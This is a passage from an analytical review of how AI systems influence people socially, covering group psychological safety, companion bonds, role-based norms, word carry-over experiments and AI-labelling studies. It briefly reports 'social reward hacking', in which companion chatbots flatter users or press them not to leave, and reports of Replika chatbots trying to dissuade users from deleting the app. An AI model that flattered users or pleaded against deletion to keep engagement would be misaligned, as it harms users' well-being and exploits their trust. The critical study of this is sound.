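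The politeness experiment involved one person and one machine, but in a group, an AI system can also affect people it never addresses. When Robin challenges Ines three times in a row, Daniel learns what happens to people who raise doubts in this thread. If he keeps a doubt to himself as a result, Robin has influenced him.

The risk here is to what researchers call psychological safety, group members' sense that they can speak up, disagree or admit an error without being punished. Yan and colleagues, whose experiment placed undisclosed AI teammates in small groups, measured it separately from task performance. They argue that better performance does not make a collaboration successful if people no longer have a say in it. They also describe the choice of an AI system's persona, its stable manner of communicating, as "a form of social governance". If one persona encourages objections and another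 discourages them, whoever picks the persona has some control over which objections the panel hears.

A human-sounding name is probably not enough to make an AI system a member of a group in this sense. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Siemon, Elshan and colleagues studied text-based teamwork and found that people's motivation to contribute depended on how socially present an AI teammate seemed. Part of this effect came through people's willingness to depend on others and their commitment to the team. Simple human-like features did not produce the effect by themselves. This suggests that how Robin takes part in the hiring panel matters more than its name.

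### Bonds formed over time

Kirk and colleagues begin with a blogger who chatted with an AI character for hours without a break and fell in love with it without expecting or wanting to. They see such stories as an early sign that people are moving from single exchanges with AI systems to something they experience as a relationship. Their argument depends little on whether the system feels anything, since one-sided relationships between humans also affect people's behaviour and well-being.

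They take three features of close relationships from social psychology:

- **Interdependence:** what each party does affects how things turn out for the other.
- **Irreplaceability:** the relationship would lose its character if someone else took one party's place.
- **Continuity:** past dealings influence later ones.

When Kirk and colleagues wrote in early 2025, chatbots typically started each conversation afresh and remembered little about the user. They expected this to change as systems became more personalised and took on more tasks. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) report in *AI and My Values* that many commercial chatbots now have built-in memory.

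Kirk and colleagues think these relationships complicate AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human goals and values. Developers usually specify what people want and then use people's feedback to check whether the system provides it. Both steps assume that the system does not influence people's wishes and judgements. But months of conversation may change what a user wants, and fondness for the system may make her rate its answers more generously. Developers would then be evaluating the system against wishes it had helped to shape. Kirk and colleagues use the term *socioaffective alignment* for aligning a system with human goals while taking this mutual influence into account.

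Kirk and colleagues describe a failure they call "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means achieving a high score by unintended means, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. A companion chatbot could similarly get longer conversations or higher ratings by flattering users or making them feel bad about leaving, even if this harms their long-term well-being. Training a system to win users' approval can produce flattery without anyone intending it. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that Replika's companion chatbots tried to dissuade users from deleting the app, and that people grieved when companion services closed.

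A chatbot could do all this while answering every factual question correctly, so counting bad advice would not detect it. What researchers should count instead is less clear. Friends also change what people want, usually without anyone objecting, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to distinguish legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. Without this distinction, researchers can use their account to identify flagrant cases, such as a chatbot that pleads with users not to delete it, but it gives less guidance about a user who simply enjoys a chatbot's company.

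There is also little evidence about how these bonds develop, because most experiments last a single session. Yun and colleagues had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, and 13 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. But they had just spent two hours examining what the system had inferred about their values, which may have impressed them more than the month of conversation. In *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), few of the AI companion users studied had planned how to maintain the relationship over time or considered how it might fit into the rest of their social lives.

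### Conduct that depends on the role

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that people judge an AI system's conduct by the role it fills. In their example, a user tells a chatbot that she is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss her personal life and recommends that she look for support elsewhere. This would be a serious failure in a chatbot meant to screen people for mental health problems, but it may be a sensible limit for one that teaches maths.

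Their model, first developed for human relationships, describes four functions that a relationship can serve. *Care* means helping according to need, without expecting a particular benefit in return. *Transaction* means exchanging benefits and keeping track of who owes what. *Hierarchy* coordinates people with unequal authority, and *mating* covers sexual partnership. Each type of relationship calls for some of these functions and discourages others, so the same act can be acceptable in one and shocking in another. A parent who doesn't feed a hungry child will face harsh judgement, while a restaurant owner who doesn't feed someone who hasn't paid may face little or none. In an American sample, expectations about these functions predicted people's moral judgements about human relationships better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

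AI systems don't fit the model well. People don't normally pay a close friend to listen to them, but the user of an AI friend may pay a monthly fee. The fee goes to a company, which may also gain data and attention that are worth more than the user realises. Earp and colleagues call this a "layered" relationship, because the company shapes what seems to be a conversation between two parties. They also assume that current systems have no welfare, so a favour can't benefit them. If so, a user who feels she owes her chatbot something may spend time on it that could have benefited a friend.

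The model describes what people expect but does not establish that those expectations are right. The evidence suggests that people only partly apply their expectations of humans to AI systems. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Participants considered an equal split the most appropriate choice whether a human or a language model acting for a human made the division. However, they rated the appropriateness of the possible splits differently in the two cases. Norms are even less settled in romantic relationships. The participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* were unsure whether loyalty and exclusivity could or should apply to an AI partner. A model that predicts judgements from shared expectations will be less useful where people don't yet have any.

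### How the three accounts compare

All four relational versions concern a relationship or a group, and outcomes such as trust, cohesion and people's willingness to speak up. They also allow for influence when the AI system has given no advice and nobody has made an error.

| | Automation bias | Algorithmic invisibility | Relational accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A person using an aid | A person's perception of a system | A relationship or group that includes an AI system |
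| Mechanism | Saving effort or overtrusting the aid | Being unable to allow for an unknown algorithm | Social rules, group norms, attachment or role expectations |
| Typical measure | Omission and commission errors; weight of advice | Awareness of the algorithm; beliefs formed without it | Trust, psychological safety, speaking up, attachment |
| Failure | Following wrong advice or missing a problem that a check would have revealed | Mistaking an algorithm's selection for the plain facts | Silenced objections, dependence, conduct that doesn't suit the role |
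| Remedy | Easier checking; accountability for accuracy | Telling people that an algorithm is at work | Changing the system's manner, role or place in the group |

Relational accounts have the most trouble with the row on failure. An automation researcher can compare Daniel's vote with the registration requirement. But when a panel hears fewer objections, the missing ones may have been sound or unsound, and measuring how safe people felt doesn't show which. Anyone who calls the change harmful needs a separate reason, such as evidence that the missing objections were sound or that the panel members had a right to be heard.

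### The politeness experiment, repeated

In 2022 Heyselaar repeated the 1994 experiment with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, following the original script closely. People who rated the computer on the same machine gave it an average of 5.7, as did those who used a machine next door.

The original difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large, but it came from only about 20 students. The replication was large enough to rule out a politeness effect of more than about a third of a standard deviation, though a smaller one could still exist.

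Heyselaar suggests that people treat computers socially only while the technology is new to them. She cites research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage faded after three weeks. In another study, people who talked to a chatbot over three weeks found it less likeable and felt less intimacy with each session. If she is right, today's chatbots could lose their social effect within a generation, and Reeves and Nass would be wrong to claim that everyone responds socially to media, whatever their experience.

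However, two experiments almost thirty years apart can't establish that novelty made the difference. The original result may have been a fluke, or at least exaggerated. Heyselaar also acknowledges that people may now assume that computers share data, in which case they might have been polite on both machines. The averages fit this explanation well. If people had stopped being polite, the rating on the same machine should have fallen towards 4.5, but it hardly changed, and the rating on the other machine rose from 4.5 to 5.7. This comparison is risky, because Dutch students in 2022 may use rating scales differently from Stanford students in the 1990s. The original experiment also had a group that answered on paper, which Heyselaar left out. Including it might have helped to show whether people were being polite on both machines.

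After the failed replication, researchers can no longer cite the 1990s experiments as proof that people automatically treat any machine socially, so those studying conversational AI must test the systems they are interested in. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* discusses Heyselaar's result but gives two reasons to expect the thesis to hold for chatbots: they are an emerging technology, and they give richer social cues than a desktop computer. If the effect depends on novelty, it should fade as people get used to chatbots, but if it depends on the cues, it should last and might even grow as the systems become better at conversation. Kirk and colleagues' account also implies that it can grow, at least for systems that remember their users.

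People may also be polite to AI systems for different reasons than they were in 1994. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised thesis, in which people gradually replace the habits they borrowed from human conversation with separate ones for machines. Some courtesy is also deliberate. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), people rated 20 ways of treating AI systems and found thanking an AI assistant the most acceptable, and someone who thinks it right to thank a chatbot is unlikely to be doing so mindlessly.

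Other experiments count against the strong claim that people treat computers just as they treat one another. Schechtman et al. had people hold a text conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies. Those who believed they were talking to a person in the next room did far more to establish a relationship than the others did. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer when they believed the interviewer was human rather than a computer. Both results are consistent with people applying social rules to computers, but more weakly than to one another. That would be enough for Robin to have some effect on Ines.

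### A new name for persuasion?

A critic could accept that AI systems influence people socially and still object that "relational" is a new name for something familiar. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, give three reasons why people might adopt an AI system's interpretation of a body of information: algorithm appreciation, over-reliance and implicit persuasion. In discussing persuasion, they mention people's tendency to treat computers as social actors, and they see no need for a separate relational category. Normative influence, which Deutsch and Gerard described in 1955, seems to cover much of what remains. For example, Ines may have stopped posting because she thought the others expected her to.

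"Persuasion" describes some of these cases poorly. The people who returned a computer's favour worked harder for it without being persuaded to believe anything. A user may agree with every argument for deleting a companion app and still be reluctant to delete it.

The point about normative influence is harder to answer, and defenders of relational accounts should probably concede most of it. In groups, normative influence is often the mechanism they have in mind. They can add that an AI system's manner, role or history with a person creates expectations, and can even change what the humans in a group expect from one another. This could be false, since people might care only about what the other humans think and ignore the AI system's manner.

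Relational accounts would be circular if Ines's silence were the only sign that Robin had changed the relationships on the panel. Dekker and Hollnagel criticised the same circularity in explanations based on complacency. To avoid this, researchers have to observe or manipulate the relationship separately from its supposed effects.

### What a relational account must predict

A relational account must predict something that automation bias and algorithmic invisibility don't. To test it, researchers would change only people's relationship with the system, while holding constant how accurate it seems, how much effort it takes to check, what information it provides and whether people know about it. If the account is right, people's behavior will change with the relationship.

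Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) came close to this design in *Can computers be teammates?* They asked 56 students to rank twelve items, including a compass, a mirror and a quart of water, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then discussed the items with a computer, whose ranking was derived from the student's by a fixed formula so that the two would disagree. If the student had ranked an item second, for example, the computer ranked it fifth. All the students therefore faced the same amount of disagreement, and they all received the same information about the items from the computer.

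The researchers varied two aspects of the relationship. They told some students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and others that they would be evaluated on their own work alone. They also told some students that they were on the "blue team" with the computer, and the others that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". The students then ranked the items again.

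Students who expected a shared evaluation moved significantly closer to the computer's ranking. The published statistics imply that the shared evaluation accounts for about 17% of the variation in how far students conformed, after allowing for the team label, and that the label accounts for less than 1%. Nass and colleagues argue that low statistical power does not explain why they found no effect of the label, but with so few students they could easily have missed a moderate one.

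As a relational account predicts, students behaved differently when they expected to be evaluated together with the computer, even though its information stayed the same. But these students also thought the information was better, so an automation researcher could say they followed the computer because they trusted it more. They might even have reasoned that the experimenters would be unlikely to tie a student's evaluation to a useless computer.

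A cleaner test would use an outcome that doesn't involve following advice. Before the hiring panel's discussion, each member could privately list their doubts about the applicants. Robin, labelled as an AI system, would give every panel the same facts without recommending anyone, briskly in some panels and gently in others. Suppose members list ten doubts on average in both conditions, but post seven when Robin is gentle and only four when it is brisk. If they still hold all ten afterwards, Robin's manner has changed only how many they share. Automation bias can't easily explain this, because there was no recommendation to follow, and neither can invisibility, because everyone knew Robin was an AI system. If they instead abandoned the doubts they didn't post because the brisk Robin seemed better informed, informational influence would be enough to explain the result.

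The account based on bonds needs a different test, since a single discussion is too short for a bond to form. Researchers could replace an assistant that someone has used for months with another that is just as accurate and has the same notes on the user's preferences, but has a new name and manner. If people relied on the old assistant only because of its record, they should rely on the new one just as much once they see that it performs as well. If bonds make an assistant irreplaceable, some people will remain reluctant to take the new one's advice, or will miss the old one even while following that advice.

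The role-based account is the easiest to test. Researchers could show people the lonely user's exchange with the chatbot, telling half that the chatbot screens for mental health problems and the other half that it teaches maths. If both halves judged its reply the same way, that would cast serious doubt on the account, however well it predicts what people think of parents and restaurant owners.

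## Whether AI influence carries over into dealings between people

A week after the online thread, the hospital's panel interviews two candidates in person, with no software in the room. If Robin's influence ended with the thread, Ines should speak as freely as she did before. On a relational account, she might stay guarded with Marta and Daniel. The interviews are a stricter test than the study by Yan and colleagues, which measured the effects of undisclosed AI personas while the AI was still in the group.

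Automation bias gives no reason to expect Ines to stay guarded, but it is compatible with influence that lasts after someone has decided. Suppose Daniel accepts the software's high score for a candidate and praises her to Marta, who then greets the candidate warmly. The score has affected how people treat one another, but Daniel's acceptance of it explains the whole effect. Carry-over therefore favours a relational account only if people's conduct changes for some reason other than believing or repeating the system's advice.

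### Words that outlast the chatbot

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two experiments that tested for carry-over. In the first, 97 people, mostly students, used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. Hidden instructions made the chatbot's drafts either warm and empathic or formal and faithful to company policy. Each participant then discussed the task face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version the participant had used. The interviewer asked, for example, how a customer service team should approach complaints.

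The researchers tested whether the chatbot's words turned up in these conversations. Anyone who has just answered complaints is likely to say "response" and "please", so a simple count of shared words would not show the chatbot's influence. They therefore used a permutation test, which estimates how much overlap would occur if it made no difference which chatbot a person had used. For each thing a participant said, they counted the words that had also appeared in that participant's own chat. They then counted again using the chat of a randomly chosen participant from the other group, and repeated the random draw 2,000 times. The difference between the counts came from words typical of one version, such as "sorry", which appeared in 35 of the empathic chats and only three of the formal ones.

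On average, each utterance shared 3.00 words with the speaker's own chat and 2.79 with a chat from the other group. Fewer than 2% of the random draws produced an overlap as large as the real one (one-sided p = 0.0185), and the result was similar when the researchers left out remarks that mentioned the AI. The effect is small, about one extra shared word in every five utterances. A further analysis that adjusted for utterance length and differences between speakers found a 16% increase. Riedl and colleagues equate this with roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, but a 16% increase adds a whole word only if about six words are already shared, which is twice the average.

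In a written test, participants described the strategies a customer service team should adopt, both before and after using the chatbot. The later answers were no more alike within each group than chance would produce (p = 0.442). The answers were short and varied a lot between people, so the test could have missed an effect, but the result does not support the stronger claim that the chatbot changed how people thought about the work as well as how they spoke.

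The participants had also, in effect, done different jobs. People with the empathic chatbot had spent the session sending apologies, so "say you're sorry" was an accurate answer when the interviewer asked how to handle complaints. The experiment measured what people told the interviewer, not how they treated her, so it can't show whether people who had used the empathic chatbot were any kinder to her.

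### A voice that gives clues

The second experiment put 69 people into 20 teams of three or four. Each team had 40 minutes on a video call to solve a puzzle by working out which patterns on a treasure chest set off each of several "curses". Every five to seven minutes, an "AI Puzzle Master" interrupted with a clue. It was a set of recordings that could not respond, which let the researchers control what each team heard and when. The clues were either helpful or unhelpful, and the voice was either an actress's or a robotic one produced by text-to-speech software. Five teams heard each of the four combinations.

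To see whether teams adopted the assistant's vocabulary, Riedl and colleagues tracked what the teams called each curse. They measured how much a team's use of a term changed after a clue mentioned it, and compared this with the change over the same minutes for terms the clue had not mentioned. On average, the assistant's term rose by 6 percentage points as a share of the names teams used for a curse. The estimates for each version of the assistant imply a rise of 15 points with the helpful human voice, 11 with the unhelpful human voice, 6 with the helpful robotic voice and none with the unhelpful robotic voice.

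The researchers argue that teams consciously resisted an unhelpful assistant's names for the curses but picked up its incidental words without noticing. The 11-point rise with the unhelpful human voice doesn't fit this well. The evidence on incidental words also comes only from "gem", because the clues never mentioned "symbols", the other incidental item the researchers tracked. One team said "diamond" seven times before the first clue mentioned gems, and then said "gem" all eight times before the next clue. But teams with a helpful assistant became less likely to use its incidental term, by 16 points. One such team trusted its assistant but kept saying "heartbreak" for the curse its assistant called "quadruple bypass".

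The assistant also directed the teams' attention. The teams talked more about a curse just after a clue about it, even when the clues were unhelpful. This result is reliable but hardly surprising, since a clue gives people a reason to discuss its subject.

The effects on the teams' relationships are harder to assess. After the puzzle, members answered a survey about their team's strategies, and the researchers used the similarity of their answers to measure shared mental models, or common understanding of the task. Members agreed most in teams with the unhelpful robotic voice and least in teams with the unhelpful human voice. The published test result is inconsistent, because an F statistic of 5.5 with 3 and 65 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.002, not the reported 0.041. The test also seems to treat the 69 people as independent, although agreement is a property of a team and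 there were only 20 teams.

Riedl and colleagues used pronouns as a sign of cohesion. "We" was the most common pronoun in teams with the helpful human voice but was rare in teams with the unhelpful human voice. They judge that cohesion was strongest in teams with the unhelpful robotic voice, and suggest that people could easily treat such an obvious machine as an outsider and unite against it. This is plausible, but they give pronoun totals only for each set of five teams, so one talkative team could have swayed the result. Every team had an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether any version made a team more or less cohesive than it would have been without one.

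Participants rated the unhelpful assistants as less trustworthy, and 77% of all participants did not consider the assistant part of their team. The researchers conclude that the assistant's influence did not depend on trust. The effect on attention supports this conclusion, but teams adopted more of the names for curses used by helpful assistants, and the researchers think greater trust may explain this. The comparison between voices is better evidence, because teams adopted more terms from the human voice although they trusted it no more than the robotic one (p = 0.57). Overtrust can't easily explain that difference, but a voice with natural intonation may be easier to follow and remember.

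### Would a printed sheet do the same?

Hearing or reading a word makes people quicker to recall it and more likely to use it soon afterward, which psychologists call priming. Priming does not require a relationship with the source, and even a radio advertisement can cause it. People working together also settle on shared names for things because it saves effort, and a team that needs a word for an odd symbol may take the first one offered. These ordinary processes could explain most of the word reuse in both experiments.

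The permutation test does not rule out priming. It shows that people reused words from their own chats more than the shared task would explain, which is what we would expect from priming. Riedl and colleagues largely accept this. They ask whether static instructions would have similar effects and answer, "Probably—and that is exactly the point." They add that an organisation can review and edit an instruction sheet, but can't check every phrase a generative system produces. That is a good reason for an employer to care about the effect, but the risk it describes comes from the quantity of unchecked text, and it is not evidence that a relationship with the system matters.

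A defender of the relational account could reply that people don't copy all sources equally. Some of the earlier research that Riedl and colleagues cite found that people matched their wording to a computer more closely than to a human, especially if they thought the computer was less able to adapt to them, while other studies found the opposite. Beliefs about a partner therefore seem to have some effect on word choice. A better experiment would give three groups the same drafts, presented as a chatbot's replies, a colleague's messages or a printed style guide, and then interview every group in the same way. If the overlap were equal in all three groups, priming would be enough to explain it.

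### Teams with and without an AI member

Neither of these experiments had a group that worked without AI. Nia Nixon and colleagues included one in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026). Graffius (2026) reports in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that the researchers compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team spent 18 minutes in a text chat discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI, a small Google model with a persona named "Clever Lamarr", wrote more than anyone else, but its messages contained the least new information. Students in the AI teams were less responsive to each other than students in the all-human teams, and felt that they belonged less and had less standing in the group. They also tended to feel less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation.

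These results come closest to what a relational account predicts, since they concern how students treated one another and how they felt about their place in the group. But the AI teams had one human fewer, so each student in them had only one fellow student to answer or be welcomed by, instead of two. Nixon's team used per-student measures to reduce this problem, but Graffius doubts that they remove it. He also points out that the researchers never varied how much the AI talked, so they can't tell whether its dominance made students feel less valued, or whether a human who talked as much would have had the same effect.

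Other comparisons give mixed results. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026), which also compared teams of three humans with teams of two humans and an AI, found no significant difference in how many turns members took. Word counts were more uneven in the AI teams, probably because AI teammates write so much. People showed slightly more uptake of politeness than the AI did, but that difference was not significant either. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial, all-human teams reported more mutual learning and more inclusive consideration of ideas than teams with an AI.

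Georganta (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member*, found lower trust between members in teams of one human and one AI than in teams of two humans. The AI is the human's only partner in the human-AI pairs, so this result reflects trust in the AI, not dealings between people. Three-member teams are more relevant here, and Georganta found no difference in team trust between those with an AI and those without.

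### Longer acquaintance

Relationships take time to develop, and most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams that chatted with the same AI teammate, "Alex Ivy", for about ten minutes a week over five weeks. The AI questioned quick agreement in nine teams and encouraged quieter members to contribute in the other eight. The analysis leaves out one session because of a technical fault.

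Students used somewhat more social language towards the supportive version, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). They rated that version less helpful in every session, but the teams that worked with it started below the others and finished above them on a short survey of how well members combined ideas and handled disagreement (p = 0.015). Positive words in students' spoken reflections followed the same pattern. Agreement between students in the chats also seemed to follow it, but this result disappeared when the researchers used a validated list of agreeing words. The evidence for better collaboration therefore comes from students' own descriptions of it rather than from their messages to one another.

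Nixon and colleagues tested these patterns on the same data that had suggested them, so they call the tests robustness checks rather than confirmations. They also revised both versions of the AI after the first session, which they think doesn't distort the comparison because both versions changed in the same ways at the same time. But the same change may have helped one version more than the other, and the supportive teams' low starting point was measured before the revision.

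It is also unclear whether the AI's support contributed to the improvement. Teams that found the AI less helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.64), and some students called the supportive version an "annoying cheerleader". Nixon and colleagues suggest that teams may have bonded by coping with the AI, much as Riedl and colleagues suggest for the unhelpful robotic voice. That would be a real effect on relations between people, but other shared frustrations, such as faulty equipment, might produce it too.

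Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, gave people much more contact with an AI. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's loneliness, relationships or social health, which includes a sense of belonging in a community. This counts against any general claim that regular conversation with an AI changes how people get on with others. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion and talk to it for hours, because these participants were paid to use the chatbot briefly.

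Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their dealings with family and friends more. Guingrich and Graziano propose that people who want company see more humanity in the chatbot, and that this strengthens its effect on their other relationships. But they did not experimentally vary how humanlike participants found the chatbot, and they relied on self-reports for both this perception and the effect on relationships. Their measure of the size of the effect also counted help and harm alike. It may identify participants who believed that the chatbot mattered to their relationships, whether or not those relationships changed.

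### Conduct towards the next person

Two experiments tested more directly how people behave towards someone else after using a chatbot. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed with a chatbot whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each person's chatbot either always opposed them, always agreed or gave both sides. Each person then discussed the same topic by text with a human who was secretly working for the researchers. This partner disagreed at first, using a fixed set of arguments, and gradually moved towards consensus.

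| | Chatbot opposed | Chatbot gave both sides | Chatbot agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who changed their stance after the chatbot | 59% | 31% | 33% |
| Exchanges in which they agreed with the human | 31% | 39% | 49% |
| Exchanges in which they disagreed with the human | 14% | 11% | 12% |

The changes of stance came from the conversation with the chatbot, so they are not in themselves carry-over. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was significant, although the paper's summary table also lists a significant difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots.

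How people then talked to the human is more relevant. They agreed more often after the agreeing chatbot than after the opposing one, but neither group differed significantly from people who had heard both sides. How often they disagreed hardly varied. The test also treated 502 exchanges as independent although they came from only 83 people, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Song and colleagues think people may have copied the agreeing chatbot's style. Another possibility is that people who had just defended their view against a chatbot had their replies ready for the next opponent. Song and colleagues also note that social influence need not be relational and can work through how people reason about an issue.

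The chatbots may also have affected what people noticed about their human partner. Among those who liked the partner, people who had faced the opposing chatbot mostly praised the partner's reasoning, while the others more often mentioned friendliness or understanding, even though the partner had used the same arguments with everyone. These were open-ended comments from small groups, so the difference is better treated as a reason for another experiment than as a reliable finding.

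Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, told people to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral while it helped them with a company's response to complaints about a dangerous toy. Participants then wrote to Jamie, a fictional subordinate who had forgotten a required product test. Raters scored 151 of these emails for hostility, and those from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.08, compared with 1.21 for people who had praised it. Only the blame and praise groups differed significantly, so it's unclear whether blaming ChatGPT made people harsher or praising it made them gentler.

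People carried over their own tone, which the experimenters had assigned, not the AI's. Someone told to scold a colleague over a draft might have written to Jamie the same way. Bernays and colleagues give a reason to care how people talk to chatbots, but their experiment is weak evidence that chatbots themselves influence how people treat one another.

### Which results automation bias could explain

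| Result | Could automation bias explain it? |
|---|---|
| People repeat the chatbot's words in an interview | In part, if they accepted its drafts as the right way to answer complaints; priming could explain the rest |
| Teams discuss whatever a clue mentions | Yes, where they followed a wrong clue instead of checking the chests |
| Teams adopt more terms from a human voice | Not through overtrust, since they trusted both voices equally |
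| Students respond less to one another when an AI is present | Possibly, if they left some of the thinking to the AI |
| People change their stance after an opposing chatbot | Not in the strict sense, because the question had no clear right answer; persuasion is enough |
| People agree more with a human after an agreeing chatbot than after an opposing one | No, because the chatbot gave no advice on how to treat the human |
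| People write harsher emails after blaming ChatGPT than after praising it | No, because there was no advice to follow |

Automation bias therefore can't explain every effect that reaches another person. But practice could explain the difference in agreement, and people's own mood the harsher emails. The students' reduced responsiveness is the most promising case for a relational account, and its rival explanations are the easiest to test. Researchers could compare teams of three students with teams of three students and an AI, so that every student had the same number of human partners, and vary how much the AI talked. They could then remove the AI and give each team a second problem. If students kept ignoring one another's messages without an AI to rely on, saving effort by relying on it couldn't be the whole explanation.

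## Whether knowing about the AI weakens its influence

In the experiment where students repeated ChatGPT's words to an interviewer, everyone knew they had been using ChatGPT, so it can't show whether people who didn't know would have repeated more. Other researchers have tested the effect of knowing by telling some people they are dealing with an AI and telling others nothing or something false.

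The three accounts differ on whether knowing about the AI weakens its influence. If the problem was invisibility, telling Daniel that software ranked the applicants should make him defer less to the list. If the problem was automation bias, the news could raise or lower his deference, depending on what he thinks of software. The Greek teachers deferred more to a harsh mark when they thought an AI had given it. On relational accounts, Robin's brisk manner should still influence Ines after she learns that Robin is software.

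If labelling an argument as AI-written did not change its influence, that would be some evidence against the invisibility account but would give little support to the relational accounts. A good argument may persuade people regardless of who wrote it, and none of the three accounts is needed to explain that.

### Presence and identity

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a short text in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every text. Some participants saw a label saying the author was an expert AI model, some saw one saying it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. Of those who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the text, 31% thought an AI had, and the others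 were unsure.

Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more). The increases with the AI label and with no label differed by only 0.11 points, with an interval of about two points either way.

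These intervals do not rule out a modest effect, since a loss of 2.89 points would be almost a third of the average persuasion, but a label that removed most of the persuasion would have shown up clearly. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, although the paper's abstract lists age among the characteristics that made no difference.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether labelling a chatbot as AI makes it less persuasive. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it identifying the chatbot as AI. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 3.7 points as negligible,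 and the result met that test.

However, 98–99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. Three in ten of the unlabelled group remembered a label that wasn't there. The experiment is good evidence that such a label is redundant on an obvious chatbot, but it can't show whether knowing about the AI weakens its influence, because almost everyone knew. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that labels might still be useful in feeds, where people may not otherwise know the source.

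A better test needs people who believe that their partner is human. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they believed or another of their beliefs that experts reject. The researchers introduced GPT-4o to some as an AI and to others as an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference. Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in words that clearly implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI. Allowing for these suspicions did not change the result.

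*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for beliefs about COVID-19 but got a different result. Confidence in these beliefs fell by 7 points when people knew their partner was an AI, and by about 13 when they believed it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting people to feel less judged by a machine and so be persuaded more easily, but participants found the AI-labelled partner less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom.

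The gap may be smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their supposedly human partner was human, and people whom the conversation had not persuaded may have been more likely to doubt it. If none of the 87 had changed their minds at all, including them would have cut the average fall under the human label to just under 9 points and removed most of the gap. That assumption is extreme, though, and the excluded people had started with much the same beliefs as the rest.

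The effect of knowing may also depend on the subject. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about AI when their health is involved, and that they may have become more cautious generally since Boissin's team collected its data. Even so, people who knew they were talking to an AI changed their minds in both experiments.

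Each of these studies involves only one author or partner, so people who learn that an AI is present also learn which participant it is. On the hiring panel, members given a general notice about AI would have to guess who the AI was, and they might guess badly, as people did in Yan and colleagues' experiment. Ines might discount Daniel's posts because she mistakes him for the AI.

### Thinking less of the source

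In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Jess Hohenstein and colleagues studied people who exchanged messages with the help of AI-suggested replies. People thought worse of partners whom they suspected of using the suggestions, but actual use made partners seem closer and more cooperative.

A label can change what people think of the source without changing how much the message persuades them, so results like this don't necessarily show that labels protect people from AI influence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share the advice. In *From AI labels to trust*, labels made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not directly affect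 viewers' trust or their intention to share them. A less trusted source can even be more persuasive. Song and colleagues found that the chatbot that always opposed people changed the most minds, although people trusted it less than the other chatbots.

A person can rate an argument as weak and still be moved by it, which explains some apparent contradictions in this research. For example, the same survey reports that people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI rather than a human. Gallegos and colleagues, whose result seems to conflict with this, measured support before and after reading instead, because earlier research had found that ratings of political texts don't reliably indicate their effect.

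The Debrief reports a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. The study measured credibility ratings, so it doesn't establish that disclosure made anyone believe something false. But it suggests that a small average effect of disclosure could hide two larger effects in opposite directions.

On the hiring panel, a label might lower Ines's rating of Robin's judgement from 7 to 5 out of 10 while she still withholds as many doubts as before. The label's effect would then show up in a survey about trust but not in a count of her posts.

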